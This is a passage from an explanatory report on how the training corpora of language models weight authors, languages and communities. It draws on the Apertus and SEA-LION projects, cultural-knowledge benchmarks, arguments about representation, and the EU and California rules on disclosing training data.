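When building Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues went further than most developers of web-trained models in respecting opt-outs. They collected the January 2025 robots.txt files of the largest domains in their data. If a site blocked any of the main AI crawlers, they removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. If they found no file, they treated the site's text as usable. Site owners, rather than the people who comment on their sites, therefore still control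 consent.

Users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, can also volunteer feedback as data to help improve Apertus, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

Control over one collection doesn't stop a company from finding recordings of the language elsewhere. OpenAI trained its speech recognizer Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including more than 1,300 hours it labelled as Māori. Te Hiku Media objected that nobody had asked Māori people. Its licence could protect the 300 hours it held, but not recordings already online.

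### Repeating a small group's text

When a group has little text, developers can make the model train on it more often. Suppose that a corpus has a billion tokens, and 50 market traders in Leeds wrote 10 million of them, or 1%. To raise a share *s* to a new share *s′* by repetition alone, the number of copies must be

$$r = \frac{s'(1-s)}{s(1-s')} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.99}{0.01 \times 0.90} = 11$$

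With eleven copies, the traders' text fills 110 million of the corpus's 1.1 billion tokens. If the 50 traders all wrote the same amount, each one's share of the corpus rises from 0.02% to 0.2%. If one of them wrote half of the traders' text, that trader's text alone makes up 5%. The copies add no new traders. To reach 10% with new text instead, the project would need another 500 traders who write as much on average as the first 50.

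Suppose the traders say yes to closing the centre to cars 30% of the time and everyone else says yes 80% of the time, and each group's share of the writing on this question matches its share of the whole corpus.

| Context | Yes before repetition | Yes after repetition |
|---|---|---|
| No hint about the writer | 79.5% | 75% |
| A phrase that only traders use | 30% | 30% |

Repeating the traders' text changes the general prediction a little, but it doesn't change an ideal prediction in contexts where only traders write, because every count there grows by the same factor. Likewise, repeating all the Romansh text in a corpus can't change which opinions are most common in Romansh. If most of that text comes from local governments, a perfectly trained model would continue Romansh sentences as a local government would, with or without the repetition.

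Real models fall short of that ideal, and repeating a source can help them by lifting it above the minimum share that a small model needs to learn from it. But in 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that the value of repeating text eventually fell to zero, although training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as having new text.

Repeated text is also easier for a model to memorize, which matters when a few identifiable people wrote it. The Apertus team reduced this risk by leaving about 2% of tokens out of the loss, so that the model never learns a passage without gaps. The model generally didn't reproduce passages word for word, even those the team had inserted 128 times. The exceptions were mostly famous texts, such as Shakespeare's plays, which also appear across the web in slightly different formats.

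SEA-LION 4.8 uses sampling weights, which have a similar effect to repetition. Question-and-answer text in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese is given a weight of 10 each. But developers count text in tokens, and the tokenizer from Nvidia's Nemotron splits Tamil, Khmer and Lao into about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's previous tokenizer. An equal share of tokens can therefore hold far fewer Tamil sentences than Indonesian ones. The developers kept the tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the pretrained model, so Nvidia's choice of tokenizer still limits what a Singaporean project can do for Tamil.

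### Tests of cultural knowledge

A model can write fluent Burmese but answer questions about Burmese life poorly, so fluency tests alone can't show whether these projects work. *CultureSynth* (2025) found that larger models did better on cultural questions in every language tested, so the fairest comparisons are between models of similar size.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues gave finished assistants five tests of cultural and regional knowledge, including one they had written about Switzerland. The scores below are percentages.

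| Model | Average of five tests | Swiss questions |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 61.5 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 70.0 |

Among small models, the Swiss model Apertus did best on knowledge of Switzerland, but among large models, an American and a Chinese model both did better than Apertus. Its pretraining included no extra Swiss text. The team had collected 6.8 billion tokens of it but left it out to keep pretraining as neutral as possible. The comparison therefore tests whether broad language coverage and respect for opt-outs give a model more cultural knowledge than its rivals, and at the larger size they did not. However, Apertus translated between German and Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers, better than Llama 3.3 70B in every written variety tested.

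SEA-LION's developers compared their finished models with Nvidia's assistants of the same size, which makes it easier to see what the regional training added. On their cultural tests, a model that does no better than guessing scores 0.

| Language | Nvidia 30B | SEA-LION 30B | Nvidia 120B | SEA-LION 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.7 |
| Filipino | 52.2 | 65.4 | 53.1 | 71.7 |
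| Indonesian | 56.1 | 58.3 | 48.8 | 67.9 |
| Malay | 31.9 | 45.4 | 41.5 | 54.9 |
| Tamil | 10.2 | 3.3 | 18.8 | 47.5 |
| Thai | 50.7 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 62.0 |
| Vietnamese | 39.5 | 50.3 | 35.5 | 50.8 |

The larger model improved in all seven languages, by 12 to 38 points, which is the best evidence here that regional training can add cultural knowledge. The smaller model's results were mixed, and it did worse in Thai and Vietnamese than Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a newer Nvidia model of the same size that scored 65.6 in Thai and 62.8 in Vietnamese.

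The gains don't all come from new pretraining text. Filipino scores rose by 13 and 19 points, although the continued pretraining had no dedicated Filipino text. Those gains may come from the post-training, which did include Filipino, and from transfer from related languages. AI Singapore also runs the test suite, though native speakers helped plan and build it.

General models have the regional gaps these projects are meant to fill. In *Leveraging Wikidata*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, tested in Spanish, correctly answered 88.0% of questions about Spain and 81.5% of those about Spanish-speaking Latin America. But in the same paper, PatagonIA, a model specialized in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general models.

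Human judges reached a similar result in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025). They rated answers about the societies of six countries, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best or tied with models such as HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver. GPT-4o may have done well because it is larger, but OpenAI doesn't publish its size.

Igbo, a Nigerian language, is a more favourable case. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), AfriqueQwen, a model with 14 billion weights adapted for African languages, scored in the same middle group as Llama 3.3 70B and a 120-billion-weight OpenAI model. Those models are five to nine times its size, which suggests that the adaptation helped. Even so, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about five times as high on cultural knowledge as the next best model. In the same study, an automated judge gave the answers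 much higher marks than Igbo experts did, which is a reason for caution about any cultural test graded by a model.

A small corpus seems to limit what a model knows more than how well it uses the language. *Latxa* (2024) describes continued pretraining of Llama 2 on a Basque corpus of 4.2 billion tokens. The largest model beat GPT-4 Turbo on Basque language exams but did worse on reading comprehension and on questions that required a lot of knowledge. Both models are old now, but the same limit probably still applies, because a few billion tokens can cover a language's grammar much more fully than its speakers' knowledge of chemistry or law.

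Most of these tests measure what a model knows about a place, not whether it shares the values of the people there. A model could describe a Burmese wedding in detail and still give answers typical of Sweden in a values survey. One of SEA-LION's Filipino tests comes closer to measuring values, because the model has to respond in a culturally appropriate way to everyday situations that Filipino speakers helped write. Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems, as Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*.

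### Who speaks for the community?

A national corpus also overrepresents some authors. About two-thirds of the Swiss text that the Apertus team collected and set aside consists of court decisions. Another 9% comes from parliamentary business and debates, and the rest comes from Swiss websites and Romansh sources. Adding all of it would have given judges and members of parliament far more weight than Swiss bus drivers, because courts and parliaments publish a lot of text that others may legally reuse. A government's own news can gain weight in the same way, since the scripted articles that Waight and colleagues found across the Chinese web would also enter a Chinese national corpus.

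Majority languages have a similar advantage. In SEA-LION's mixture, Indonesian has a weight of 10 for question-and-answer text and 2 for translations. Javanese, the first language of tens of millions of Indonesians, has only translations, with a weight of 0.25. European colonists brought all three of Latam-GPT's languages to the region, so speakers of Quechua or Guaraní are represented mainly by what they or others wrote in Spanish. Semana's *Entrenan una inteligencia artificial para hablar lenguas indígenas* (2026) reports on a separate effort to give Indigenous communities a presence in AI.

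Translation can make a corpus look more local than it is. A translated page uses a community's words but usually keeps the original author's subjects and judgments. Much of the web text in the smallest languages is Bible translations and Wikipedia pages. Masakhane's early translation systems relied heavily on a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts, because the collection covered hundreds of languages that had little other translated text. African speakers evaluated those systems, but a religious organization based in the United States had supplied most of the training sentences.

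Outside authors also influence a model, less visibly, through synthetic text and feedback from other models. During SEA-LION's post-training, a larger Nvidia model scored each token the new model produced, and training moved the new model towards the larger one's choices. The developers then merged the result with Nvidia's own assistants. Both steps probably improved the model's abilities, but they also pulled it back towards the people whose text and ratings had shaped Nvidia's models.

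Even Apertus, which was trained from scratch, later depended on foreign models. Its developers used Llama and Qwen models to generate many of the answers for preference training. A reward model built on Llama scored answers to ordinary questions, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored answers to controversial ones by how well they followed the Swiss AI Charter, a list of 11 principles the developers drew from Swiss constitutional values. The charter limits which answers can be rewarded, but whether a particular answer counts as neutral or respectful still depends on Qwen. Only 226 of the roughly four million fine-tuning examples were about the charter itself. This is an extreme case of the drop in cultural content that Sahu and colleagues found between multilingual web text and post-training data.

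To check that the charter reflects Swiss values, the team surveyed 163 residents of Switzerland. Leaving out neutral answers, 97.3% of responses agreed with its principles. This shows that few people object to the charter, but not that it is distinctively Swiss, since people almost anywhere would probably agree that an AI should give clear answers and prevent harm. The respondents also judged the principles one at a time, but people's values differ most in how they trade one principle off against another. In a second task, respondents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning well ahead of sustainability and collective decision-making. The team plans to open the charter to revision by the public and other institutions.

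Respecting owners' rights can also lower a model's performance. When the Apertus team removed post-training data with restrictive licences from one mixture, the average score on 13 tests fell from 0.443 to 0.417. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept this loss for the sake of responsible development. Larger developers that don't accept it may offer more capable models, which people in Switzerland are free to use instead.

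The projects have reasonable replies to some of these objections. SEA-LION's developers acknowledge the missing Filipino text and the poor tokenizer, but argue that adapting a strong model brings large gains without the expense of training a new one. The Apertus team has released its data pipeline and training code, so a critic can count the Romansh documents or retrain the model with the Swiss text included. The paper on sovereign models warns that its results don't count against the practical value of models made for a particular country. A country may also want a model it can run on its own computers and that a foreign company can't withdraw.

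That last benefit depends on the terms of access. Latam-GPT runs on Microsoft's cloud service, and in October 2026 Microsoft agreed to provide $250,000 in credits to support it until February 2027. The developers describe the model as open, but according to TeleSemana, the agreement doesn't specify on what terms others may modify or reuse it.

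## Should authors count as people the model represents?

The debate over whether models should represent authors is partly about what a corpus is. Communities that build their own corpora usually assume that their members deserve more weight in what models learn, while others see no reason why writing a web page should give anyone a say in how an AI system behaves.

### Weights that nobody defended

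On one view, a corpus is a hidden collective decision. Like a voting rule, it combines many people's judgments under a set of weights. Anyone proposing a referendum on closing the centre of Leeds in which ten people out of a hundred held 91% of the votes would have to justify that split. On this view, a developer whose corpus weights people just as unequally has to justify it too.

English supplied 93% of GPT-3's training text, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that such a skew elevates the values of the dominant contributors and marginalises other people's. It calls this an epistemic injustice, a philosophers' term for wronging people as sources of knowledge. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) adds that a corpus reflects its makers' attitudes, including their attitudes to copyright and legal risk. Some makers choose a viewpoint on purpose. The training data for GPT-NL, for example,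 is meant to reflect a European one. If developers are already making such choices, it seems fair to ask for their reasons.

The best reply is that a model's behaviour needs justifying, rather than its corpus. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can give minority views extra weight during training. An unrepresentative corpus could therefore produce a fair assistant. But someone still has to choose the weights, and reweighting can't recover the views of people who wrote nothing.

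### Writing is not voting

A second view is that writing can't count as voting, because authors like the bus driver in Leeds never meant to influence an AI system. The driver's comment gives a model knowledge and concepts, but no authority to speak for anyone.

*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations* (2024) presents software for finding values in texts and warns users not to attribute those values to a text's author, who may not have intended them. If one text is such poor evidence of what its author values, combining a billion texts doesn't produce a record of what people want.

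Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, argues that language models give people access to stored intellect. He takes the term from the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, from intellect, the shared stock of conventions and reasoning that people hand down. Intellect includes the alphabet, which millions of people learn though they could never have invented it. Someone who uses the alphabet doesn't represent its inventors, and a defender of the second view could say the same of a model and the authors whose text it was trained on.

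A model learns knowledge and values from the same sentences. It can't learn what people consider a rude reply without absorbing some of their judgments about rudeness. Training on China's scripted newspaper articles made a model's answers more favourable to the government, though nobody had given those articles authority over chatbots. If writing a text doesn't count as a vote on a model's values, a developer can't excuse a slanted answer by saying that it reflects what people wrote.

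### Models as social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare language models with markets, bureaucracies and elections. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and an election result condenses millions of opinions. Both discard most of the detail, but they let strangers coordinate. A language model condenses text and can also rearrange it for a new purpose. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

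Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi develop the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They call such simplified representations coarse-grainings, and argue that what a simplification leaves out often determines who gains from it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners could then mix good grain with poorer grain until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to organize against a system that looked technical and was hard to explain. A home inspector whose page gets a low score from a quality filter is in a similar position.

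Farrell and Shalizi also warn that a model may do badly with requests from people who have little text in the corpus. It may give no sign that its answers are unreliable.

The weakest part of this view is its claim that models aren't agents. Shalizi goes further and denies that they reason or plan. That no longer fits the leading systems, which carry out long tasks and prove new theorems. The comparison with markets can still hold, because an agent can also be a lossy summary of other people's writing. But post-training can give a model preferences that few authors shared, and an account of the relationship between users and authors will miss them. The view is also more useful for identifying who wins and loses than for establishing what arrangement would be fair.

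### Proportional to whom?

People who want a fairer corpus often ask for a more representative one without saying whom it should represent. It could represent authors, speakers of each language, the model's users, or the people its answers affect.

Suppose 1,000 people live in one part of Leeds, and 600 of them mainly speak English and 400 mainly speak Urdu. The council is considering closing the main road to cars and uses an AI assistant to answer residents' questions about the plan. A hundred residents have written about the plan online, and 200 use the assistant. Eighty percent of English speakers and 30% of Urdu speakers support the closure, and these rates are the same among authors, users and everyone else. The closure would send traffic down side streets where 250 people live, most of them Urdu speakers.

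| What the corpus is proportional to | Urdu speakers' share | Support for the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | 2% | 79% |
| Authors | 5% | 78% |
| Users of the assistant | 20% | 70% |
| Speakers of each language | 40% | 60% |
| People on the side streets | 70% | 45% |

The closure has majority support by every count except the last.

Counting each author equally would correct for how much each person writes, but would still ignore everyone who doesn't write. Counting speakers includes those people, though it treats each language group as a unit and may hide disagreements within it. Counting users makes commercial sense, but people stop using an assistant that serves them badly, so they would count for even less.

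Counting the people affected has the strongest democratic justification. It follows what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. But this approach is also the hardest to apply to a general-purpose corpus, because the affected group changes with every use. A developer settles the corpus before anyone knows whether the model will discuss a road in Leeds or screen job applicants in Lagos. The principle is more useful to the council, which knows which residents will get the traffic and can consult them.

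### Proportionality and human rights

A corpus drawn in proportion to the world's population could also give more weight to views hostile to women and minorities. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders but 23% of people in Tajikistan said that a man is never justified in beating his wife. A model that matched opinion in every country would have to treat whether a man may ever beat his wife as an open question in some of them.

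Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether models with less Western values conflict with human rights more often. They gave five models questions from the survey and, for each model, ranked 66 countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's. They then correlated that ranking with the countries' rankings on each of the five WEIRD traits. The first column of figures below averages the five correlations, so a higher number means a more WEIRD model.

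For the human-rights test, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM classified whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models classified it as one. The remaining columns give the percentage of answers that counted as violations.

| Model | WEIRD correlation | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
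|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to give answers that violate human rights. That is true in comparison with GPT-4, but GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, did about as badly as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and worse than BLOOM under all three regional charters. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3 are about equally WEIRD, yet their violation rates under the Universal Declaration differ by up to 2.8 points, not much less than the 3.7-point gap between the best and worst of all five models. The clearest finding is that GPT-4 gave the fewest offending answers, which may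 be due to its post-training.

Some of the violations are also doubtful. The judges counted it as a violation when GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running for office, but that answer describes elections and doesn't endorse the practice. Other violations are clearer. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children "is not a real man", which is plainly discriminatory. The judges' verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, and most of their errors were on cases where the reviewers had disagreed with each other.

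The study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't show what adding more people's text to a corpus would do. The difficulty remains in principle, because the survey answers from Tajikistan are real. One response is to separate what a model understands from what it endorses. A model needs text by people who defend wife-beating if it is to explain their reasoning or argue with them, but its developer can still train the assistant to reject the practice. Many democracies similarly protect certain rights from majority votes.

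Zhou and colleagues suggest writing human-rights principles into a model's training, though they expect this to resolve only part of the tension. Somebody has to choose the principles, and human-rights charters differ in emphasis. The African charter, for example, gives more attention to collective rights. Attempts to protect people can also backfire. *From Bias to Positionality* notes that the filter meant to remove harmful content from C4 also removed text about LGBTQ people.

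### Authors and people who are absent

An author can have a claim against a developer without having a claim to be represented by the model. The driver might object to the developer using the comment, or want credit or payment for it, even if thousands of other comments make the same points. These claims concern what the developer took, and they would be just as strong if the comment had no effect on the model's opinions.

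Farrell and colleagues see the dispute over payment as an old one. Writers and publishers need each other, but publishers profit from cheap writing and writers from cheap distribution. They expect this conflict to be sharper with language models, because a few owners control systems that can process everyone's text at once. Crediting writers is at least technically possible, since researchers with access to both the model and its corpus can estimate which documents most influenced an answer.

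Someone who has never written anything online has no such claim, since no one copied their work. Their complaint is that the model was trained mainly on other people's descriptions of them and may serve them badly as a result. Paying authors by the word wouldn't help them, and would send the most money to the people who already have the most influence on the model. Letting authors refuse the use of their work, through crawler opt-outs or licences like Te Hiku Media's, could leave even less training text by a group that has written little.

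Collecting new text from absent people would address their complaint more directly. It would also make them authors, with the same claims to consent and payment as the driver.

### What the disclosure laws require

People need to know something about what a corpus's weights are before they can argue about whether those weights are fair. The European Union and California now require developers to publish information about their training data.

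The AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. One aim, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data. Providers use the template to list the languages, the main public datasets, the crawlers used and the models that generated any synthetic text. They report the total amount of text only as one of three ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens", and don't have to give the exact mix of sources.

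The list of websites would be the most useful item for measuring author skew. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says large developers are supposed to name the top 10% of the domains they crawled, by amount of content. The explanatory notice lets developers give this information "in a summarised narrative form", which may be why some have treated the names as optional. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

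California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post the sources and approximate size of their datasets and to say whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. An early draft required "a description" of the data, but Shen and colleagues recount that legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility. The law names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) advises companies that substantially modify someone else's model to check whether the law covers them, so it may reach well beyond the big laboratories.

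### What developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents for California on time, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. They took longer to comply in Europe. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found no EU summaries from those three companies, or from Meta, Mistral or xAI. The researchers graded four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. Apertus, the Swiss model, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Microsoft's document got a D and an F.

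By early August, when enforcement began, developers had published many more summaries, though most were vague. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports average grades of about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it crawled. Many said they used Common Crawl without saying which of its archives, so outsiders couldn't look up the pages. The only summary from a Chinese company was MiniMax's.

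OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text with "strong English coverage", which could mean 50% English or 93%. The template calls for domain names, but OpenAI lists kinds of site, including technical repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". The last category could include Reddit, a parenting forum or the news site where the driver commented. The summary contains no information about who wrote the text, and the template doesn't call for any.

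Developers have reasons to be vague. Shen and colleagues point out that a detailed disclosure can invite copyright or privacy lawsuits that cost far more than a fine for disclosing too little. The EU also deliberately protects trade secrets in its rules.

Even a full list of domains wouldn't be enough to measure author skew. A researcher could match Wikipedia and GitHub with surveys of their contributors, but would also need to know how many tokens came from each site after filtering and repetition. Shen and colleagues conclude that checking whether a dataset is representative takes a large random sample or the whole dataset. Neither law requires developers to provide either one.

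A random sample of 10,000 documents would be enough for an outsider to estimate the share in English with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The outsider could also examine the documents' topics and political stances. The writers would be harder to study, because identifying them would mean investigating people like the driver, who may have had good reasons for posting under a made-up name.
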